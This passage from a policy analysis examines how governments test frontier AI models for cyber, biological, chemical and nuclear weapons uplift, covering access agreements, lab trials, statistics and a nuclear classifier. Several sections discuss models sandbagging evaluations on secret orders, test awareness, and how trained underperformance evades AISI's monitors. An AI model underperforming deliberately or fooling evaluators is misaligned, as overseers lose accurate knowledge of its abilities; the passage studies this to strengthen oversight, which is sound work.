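Keeping the benchmark itself secret is defensible, because published questions can end up in a model's training data and a list of hacking skills that worry the NSA would also interest attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. The administration could disclose how long the government usually gets, which companies take part and who qualifies as a trusted partner without revealing any questions.

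The US government has since added checks that companies run themselves. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and administration officials met them on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signers as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House described controls meant to stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". That mainly addresses models that disobey, and the accord's published milestones don't include measuring uplift.

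The US government can also block a model without testing it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way argues that the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. So the decision came from a different part of the government than the one the agreements had given access to Anthropic's models.

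### Britain loses access and regains it

British access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

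British officials played down the effect, and ministers never confirmed any general loss of access. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with developers and the US government. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents it as a US reversal that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for.

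The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement didn't name every model. The announcement therefore doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

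Nobody broke an agreement in this episode, because AISI had no right to the models. But for some weeks AISI, the better-funded institute, was at risk of losing access to the newest American models, while CAISI, which was better placed to get them, was publishing nothing. People outside the two governments had little independent evidence of a new model's uplift.

### What obedience would change about access

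Developers could give testers access to an obedient model more easily. Today, a developer that wants to show testers a model's full ability has to switch off filters and perhaps retrain the model to refuse less. If the model reliably did what its controller intended, the developer could authorise the testers and tell the model to help them with everything, which might take an afternoon. The model also wouldn't attack software outside the test.

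The drawback is that an obedient model would also carry out a secret order to fail the tests. A company that wanted to avoid a covered designation under the executive order could give such an order without knowing what was in the classified benchmark, since a capable model could recognise a hacking task.

Testers could guard against being misled if the agreements let them see or write the model's instructions, compare a digital fingerprint of the test copy with one from the released model, and briefly retrain the copy on correct answers. The retraining might bring out ability that an order had suppressed. NIST's announcement mentions none of these powers. AISI's privileged view of how companies build their models may give it some of the same protection, but only as long as the companies support the arrangement. A company with something to hide would be the least likely to agree to such checks,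 which is a fairly strong argument for requiring them by law.

### Who could compel a test

Britain has been debating a law since at least the summer of 2026. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek points out that one difficulty in drafting such a law is defining whether testers get only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Testing the agent matters more for assessing misuse, because attackers will use whatever version works best.

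A Commons committee has since gone much further, calling for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Its report, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. A significant change in a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

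The government hasn't agreed to this. Its October measures concern defences against AI-enabled attacks, the reporting of near misses and the response to serious incidents involving AI agents. In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. That's a good point, but AISI has no equivalent of the 1833 inspectors' legal right to enter a mill without its owner's consent.

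The case for keeping the agreements voluntary is that companies may share more than a law would require. A law might require only a working copy of the released model, and companies would then supply nothing more. AISI currently gets models with the classifiers switched off and some information about how companies built them. A law can also fall behind the technology, whereas NIST says its agreements are flexible enough to respond quickly to advances. These advantages last only while a company wants to cooperate, and the most worrying test results would give it a reason to stop.

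In May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had not passed bills to give it any. According to the Congressional Research Service, one House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would outline security testing for frontier models.

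The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If the Commission can't tell from a provider's documents whether it is complying, or wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its API or to its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a provider restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

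These powers apply to models on the EU market, so the Commission will mostly check products that people already use. The Act leaves routine testing of the most capable models to the companies that make them. A tester with early access under a voluntary agreement is better placed to give advance warning of a new model's uplift.

| Who tests | What they test | When | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
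| AISI (UK) | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse, safeguards, and how models behave | Before and after release | None; access is voluntary |
| CAISI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, often with safeguards reduced and sometimes in classified settings | Before and after release | None; companies can withdraw |
| NSA and other agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability only, on a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None; the order does not authorise mandatory licensing |
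| European Commission's AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act, and serious risks across the EU | Mostly once the model is on the EU market | Can demand access, impose fines and order a withdrawal |

Even a legal power to compel testing works mainly by threatening a company's sales. If Britain had passed a testing law before September 2026, the British government could have demanded Anthropic's model while the US government asked the company to withhold it. Anthropic might well have stopped selling the model in Britain. A British law would therefore protect AISI against a company that changed its mind, but much less against the US government. Congress is in a stronger position because the companies in CAISI's agreements are American or, like Google DeepMind, American-owned, and could not easily leave the country to avoid a test.

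## Testing for biological and chemical weapons uplift

Testers can't directly measure how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because that would mean asking volunteers to make one. They use substitutes, ranging from exam questions that a computer can mark overnight to trials in which beginners spend weeks in a laboratory.

The substitutes range from tests of what the model can do on its own to trials that measure uplift itself. The tests are easy enough to repeat for every new model, but the trials take months.

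| Test | What goes in | What testers score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Hundreds of written questions on biology or chemistry | The model's answers, often against the marks of people with PhDs | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Troubleshooting tests | Descriptions or photographs of failed experiments | The model's advice, against that of experts | Whether a beginner could describe the problem or carry out the advice |
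| Protocol writing | A request for full instructions for a laboratory procedure | Whether the instructions would work | The skill of a person's hands |
| Agent tasks | A goal, with software tools and internet access | Whether the model finishes the job on a computer | Everything that happens away from the computer |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model | The specialists' opinion of that help | How much it adds to other sources, and how often non-specialists would get it |
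| Randomised trials | Two groups of people, only one of which has the model | The difference in how many succeed | Skilled attackers, and any step too dangerous to try |

### Exams that models now pass

The fullest public results are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as an overview of two years of government-led testing. AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems by then, but its results don't name models or companies, so readers can't tell which products beat the experts. As of late November 2026, AISI's publications list showed no second edition.

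AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, the output of scientific software, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the biologists. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored 60% higher. Models' chemistry scores lagged but were catching up quickly.

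The 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the lead is smaller than it sounds. The best model scored about 61%, still losing nearly four marks in ten. The PhD holders probably scored low because the questions cover so many techniques that few biologists know them all.

Troubleshooting matters more to an attacker than general knowledge does, because beginners' experiments mostly fail and a lone attacker has no supervisor to explain why. On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, PhD holders scored 44% and the most advanced models scored roughly 83%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested could. AISI also gave models photographs that a novice might take, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies, with questions in a novice's words. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three such tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025.

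AI models mark these answers, and AISI says that checking the automatic markers is still a significant part of its work. But even perfect marking would only show that good advice was available to anyone who asked properly.

In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI published another set of chemistry questions, DualChem, which it developed with the US government's CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they worked under a research agreement that the two announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions on areas such as molecular design, synthesis and information management, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%.

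Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce something useful or dangerous. This allowed Scale to compare a model's knowledge with its assessment of the request. The models' severity ratings often differed from the experts', and models that identified a question as dual-use usually answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

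Even an obedient model would have to recognise which questions its developer's rules cover, and DualChem suggests that models are poor judges of that.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. Accuracy on 600 questions doesn't measure that, because it doesn't show what a novice would do with the answers or could have found without the model. Scale keeps the questions private so that no model can train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. Scale also builds such tests commercially, and its head of policy said it could easily make more for any field the government cares about.

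### Protocols, agents and red teams

AISI has models write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for dual-use biology procedures. AI graders mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI followed some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the marks. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

AISI then compared non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for a virology procedure with non-experts who had only the internet. The model users had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so some benefit is clear. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would imply about 34% with a model, an uplift of 24 percentage points.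 If 50% had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, an uplift of 32 points.

In agent tasks the model does the work itself. AISI gave models access to web search and scientific software and had them design plasmids, the small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use. The best models could find the right sequences in public databases from high-level instructions alone, but they struggled to complete a design and made errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. AISI thinks such help might still cut a specialist job from weeks to days.

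Agent results depend heavily on the software around the model, which lets it plan, use tools and act on what they return. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that in biology such software can make a system more capable than the bare model and can also get help that the bare model would withhold. AISI admits that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't give them as much computing time as possible and doesn't always build special software for them. A well-funded attacker might do all three.

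Some developers of specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design molecules, publish only part of how their tools work, to limit misuse or protect the tools' commercial value. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test built with SecureBio of whether coding agents can reconstruct such a tool from limited public information. If agents can do this reliably, withholding the details offers less protection.

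The industry has similar worries about agents that use these tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could reduce the expertise a person needs to cause harm and increase the worst harm anyone can do. A trial with novices mainly tests the first risk. Testers would need skilled participants to learn whether a model makes a skilled group more dangerous.

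Expert red-teaming uses skilled people as testers. A specialist who gets one dangerous answer out of a model has shown that it can give one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that this isn't a stable basis for deciding whether the model would systematically help non-experts, because there is no baseline for comparison. They cite a RAND study as an exception. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert reviewers found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but RAND tested models from summer 2023, which were far weaker than current ones.

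### Beginners in the laboratory

Written tests leave out hands-on skills, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample looks wrong. In 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot to see whether a model's effect on these skills could be measured (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab volunteered to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

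On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three of the ChatGPT group's samples and two of the other group's. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what the volunteers could have done alone.

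The pilot was more useful for showing how models fail beginners. In early trial runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues think future studies should concentrate on such observations and not rely on statistical significance. That makes sense for understanding how uplift happens, but a government that wants to estimate how many more attacks would succeed also needs to measure the size of the uplift, which it can't do with ten people.

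*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

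Neither group received any training in laboratory biology beyond safety. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The five tasks simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus instead of a dangerous one. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had declared in advance that their main measure would be completion of all three. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

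The models seem to have helped with some of the steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Most people in both groups still failed to finish the harder tasks.

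Hong and colleagues suggest why the models might have helped novices so little despite scoring well on exams. Experts write the exam questions and know the right terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that the answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the separate 2026 trial mentioned earlier, in which novices did biology tasks on a computer, those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often scored higher on their own.

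AISI reports more positive results from its own laboratory studies, but gives no figures. It says that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In contrast, Hong and colleagues found that heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. The link AISI found might also exist because keen participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

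### What the null result leaves open

The 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates are only weak evidence that models don't help, because just nine of 153 people succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was therefore right to lower its estimate of epidemic risk only slightly on learning of such a result. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. A panel of specialists and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%.

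The model group's estimated success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the model group's could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. The result is therefore consistent with the models seriously hindering novices or with them letting more than two and a half times as many finish.

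The trial by Hong and colleagues would probably have missed a true doubling of the odds of finishing. By the researchers' own calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Five people in the internet group finished. If ten in the model group had finished, the test the researchers used would have given a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Thirteen would have had to finish for the difference to be significant.

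Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that it had some positive effect. The estimate for the core sequence was similar, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These are probably the best figures available for models of that period, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and both intervals include no effect as well as a doubling of success.

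Task difficulty also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI, because a model can't add much where most people already succeed. Their own task was too easy by that standard. The task in the Cambridge trial was too hard, and so few people finished it, with or without AI, that a real benefit would have been difficult to detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise dividing a task into segments and letting people attempt later ones after failing earlier ones, which would help with both problems.

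A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Such a trial would be more than three times the size of the largest public one so far, and developers would have released better models by the time the results came out. The systems that Hong and colleagues tested dated from August 2025 or earlier. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't think trials are viable for every release. They suggest running one or a few large trials, finding exactly which steps the AI helped with, and turning those steps into a cheap test for later models.

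That seems the most practical way to connect the two ends of the ladder. Britain might be able to pay for it. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and is meant partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the lab would presumably test, are also supporting it.

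### Turning scores into a judgement

Whatever the test, someone has to decide how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a method for doing this in July 2026. They call its rules "threshold exceedance criteria". The main steps are:

1. Define the non-expert. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject.
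2. Define the threat. The imagined weapon had to be able to cause at least 100 casualties, and participants had to plan every stage from getting materials to evading the authorities.
3. Compare plans. One group wrote an attack plan with a search engine, and another wrote one with the model. A third wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.
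4. Apply the rule. The model gives "material uplift" if it improves at least one score both when people write a new plan and when they revise an old one. Each improvement has to be statistically significant, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and has to equal at least 10% of the scale.

Other criteria are whether the model teaches at an expert level and whether the finished plans look reliable enough to work. Gupta and colleagues used the method to test an unreleased model with 527 participants, including 137 in chemistry and 139 in biology. They found no material uplift in chemistry or biology, but did find it in the radiological field. In chemistry, the model came close to the threshold for helping with the non-scientific parts of an existing plan.

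The experts judged the model's teaching to be at least expert-level in 69% of the chemistry cases they rated and 19% of the biology ones. But plans made with the model's help weren't much better than plans made with a search engine. Without that comparison, a tester could have concluded that the model was dangerous in both fields, which is a strong argument for including a control group whenever possible.

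The method's main strength is that the testers commit to their criteria before seeing the scores. But the 10% rule is a crude measure of danger. A model that raised a plan's estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% would quadruple the chance and still fall short, because the gain is only six points on a 100-point scale. On at least one set of ratings, the experts gave the model-assisted biology plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the model could not have added ten points on that measure, though other measures could still have triggered the rule. Yet an uplift of only 0.4 points can matter a great deal, as the invented case with a hundred attackers showed.

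Under the rule, a model also passes when uplift is simply unproven. A small or noisy study is less likely to reach statistical significance, so it is more likely to lead to a finding of no material uplift. A government worried about a rare disaster might do better to ask how large an uplift the data can rule out. The trial in Cambridge makes a tripling of novices' success look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Developers, whose own biological thresholds differ, have found it increasingly hard to give assurances about uplift. Zhang notes that after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

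### What obedience would correct

An obedient model would not deliberately underperform unless told to, which would remove one possible source of error from every test on the ladder. There is little sign that such underperformance has distorted the biology results so far. AISI used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that reasoned about deliberately doing badly, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could miss a model that hid its intentions, and the transcripts predate GPT-6 Astra, in which Apollo found signs of test awareness. Obedience would therefore help testers more with future models than it would have in 2025.

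It would not stop a model from underperforming on orders. AISI confirmed that models can subtly lower their scores when told to, even open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones. Its detection methods did well on small models and easy tasks, but their accuracy fell when a larger model used tools on a complicated task, perhaps because monitors can mistake honest errors for deliberate ones. Deliberate failure was harder to detect in models that AISI had trained to imitate weaker ones than in models it had told to underperform, so a company that wanted a harmless-looking score could train its model to underperform instead of instructing it to.

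An obedient model would still make mistakes. The models that invented red buttons and recommended the wrong materials were apparently trying to help, and a beginner would be no better at noticing such errors from an obedient model.

Obedience also wouldn't close the gap between a test and a real weapons effort. In the Cambridge trial, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project. Those tasks would stop many attackers whether or not they had a model. But a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, skilled partners or a better model, any of which could make the model's help more useful. Gupta and colleagues call the artificiality irreducible because nobody can allow participants to carry out the plans.

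Laboratory results probably look so much weaker than exam results mainly because laboratory work takes practised hands. That could change if models do the work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists AI-run automated laboratories among the developments that worry biosecurity researchers, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models connected to laboratory automation tools. An obedient model with that equipment would carry out an attacker's experiments as carefully as a scientist's. Exam and agent scores would then become better guides to the danger, and trials of novices working by hand would understate it.

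## Testing for nuclear and radiological weapons uplift

An AI company can hire biologists to write and grade tests of its model's knowledge of biology, but US law keeps much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium and enriched uranium, or using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. People need a security clearance and an official reason to see it, and few employees of AI companies have either.

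Officials have long read the Atomic Energy Act to mean that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Under the official reading, a chatbot could produce secret information from published physics papers, and the company running it might have nobody able to recognise it.

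Staff without security clearances can write test questions about nuclear weapons only from the open literature, and they can't always tell a correct design detail from a plausible mistake. Hiring a retired weapons designer wouldn't help much, since the designer could not legally explain what was wrong with an answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons.

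### How a classified test works

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden issued a national security memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

Testers usually send their questions to a model on the developer's servers. In nuclear and radiological testing, a question can itself reveal a secret, because asking about a particular component shows anyone reading the logs that the component matters. Developers therefore provide the model to the government. Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security partnerships, told WIRED in *Anthropic Has a Plan* that the company put a then-leading version of Claude into a Top Secret environment. The NNSA has since tested later versions in its own secure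 cloud.

NNSA staff then red-team the model and judge its answers against what they know. Anthropic gets back "only high-level metrics and guidance", because a more detailed report could leak secrets. For example, if the model gave three values for some quantity and the NNSA marked one correct, Anthropic would learn the true value.

The secrecy makes the verdict hard to check. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and it hasn't said publicly how many questions the NNSA asked, whether the safeguards were off, whether each test came before the model's release, or whether the NNSA measures uplift or only what the model knows. NNSA staff know which parts of an answer go beyond the open literature, so the agency could supply the baseline that expert red-teaming often lacks, but it hasn't said whether it does.

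The NNSA may soon be able to test more models. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. An agency spokesperson said it was the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for this kind of data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The NNSA linked the cloud to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI science programme, but did not mention testing commercial models. Leading developers now release new models every few months, and the NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the agency could no longer live with procurement cycles of five to seven years.

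### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started working on a filter, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier that labels conversations automatically.

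The NNSA couldn't share classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons queries, so weapons queries made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

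FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. If the reported test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that labels all 80 correctly could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong when real threats are rare. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, which the test can't rule out, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous.

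When Anthropic applied the classifier to a percentage of real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is mildly encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, so they were probably easier to spot than a careful proliferator's. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for real traffic.

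The classifier labels the subject of a conversation and would flag a wrong answer about bomb design as readily as a right one, so it doesn't measure uplift. With an obedient model, it would mostly catch requests the model had misjudged.

### Whether the tests continue

On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. The Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Those uses arguably include red-teaming Claude in a government cloud. The six months ended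 in August, and neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear tests.

There is some evidence that the order didn't end all joint work. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that by June, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government systems. An anonymous official said the model had found some within hours. But this was a cyber exercise, so it is weak evidence about whether the NNSA was still checking Claude's knowledge of weapons.

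Anthropic's system cards don't settle the matter either. Its Opus 4.6 card, from earlier in February, described the NNSA partnership as continuing. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear or radiological section. That may reflect only a policy change. On 24 February, three days before Trump's order, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.

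It is less clear whether any other developer has a similar arrangement. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream, an industry group that works on nuclear and radiological threats and publishes only after expert review. The CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing, but NIST did not mention nuclear tests or the NNSA when it announced them. OpenAI agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, but that deal is for military use and doesn't show that anyone has tested the models for nuclear uplift. The NNSA could load an open-weight model into a classified system without any agreement with its developer.

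### Knowledge and fissile material

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

A bomb designer may not need secrets. Between 1964 and 1967, in the Nth Country Experiment, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb without access to classified information. They produced a design for a plutonium weapon that the laboratory judged credible. The experiment provides a rough baseline for what people can do without AI. It suggests that a model trained only on public material could help with design, but also that capable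 people could manage without it, so for them a model might mostly save time.

The physicists in the experiment didn't have to build the bomb, which would have taken kilograms of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). A terrorist group would have to steal or buy this material. A state can make it, but that is the expensive part of building a bomb. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants, which produced the material, and about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

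The attacker's chance of success is therefore roughly the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of making a working device with it. The invented figures below show how this limits the uplift.

| Case | Chance of getting the material | Chance of a working device, given the material | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, model helps only with design | 0.1% with or without the model | Rises from 20% to 60% | 0.04 points |
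| Nuclear bomb, model also helps get the material | Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | Rises from 20% to 60% | 0.10 points |
| Radiological device, model helps only with design | 10% with or without the model | Rises from 80% to 90% | 1 point |

In the first case, the model triples the attacker's chance of making the device work but adds only 0.04 points to the overall chance of success. A test of how well a model understands bomb design could therefore produce an alarming score even though the real danger had barely changed. In the second case, a little help getting the material more than doubles the uplift. A test of nuclear physics would miss this help, which might include planning a theft, deceiving suppliers or breaking into a facility's computers.

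The distinction between material and knowledge is weaker for states. Enriching uranium and separating plutonium are engineering problems, so a model that helps solve them also helps the state get the material. Uplift also includes speed. WIRED calls nuclear weapons a "solved problem" and points out that North Korea built them without a chatbot, but that programme took decades. An obedient model would work on a state's enrichment plant for as long as the state told it to. Anthropic describes the NNSA's tests as covering "nuclear proliferation risks", which could include producing material, but it hasn't said whether the tests cover that.

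I think the difficulty of getting fissile material is a good reason to expect nuclear uplift to be small for terrorists. Testing is still worthwhile because a nuclear explosion in a city could kill a hundred thousand people, so even a small increase in its likelihood matters. Much of a test's value would be in finding out whether a model had begun to help with getting the material.

### Radiological devices

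A radiological device needs no chain reaction, so an attacker doesn't need fissile material. Hospitals and factories use suitable radioactive sources, which are much less protected than plutonium. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and opened it without knowing what it was. The contamination spread through homes and a scrapyard. Four people died, and about 250 were contaminated.

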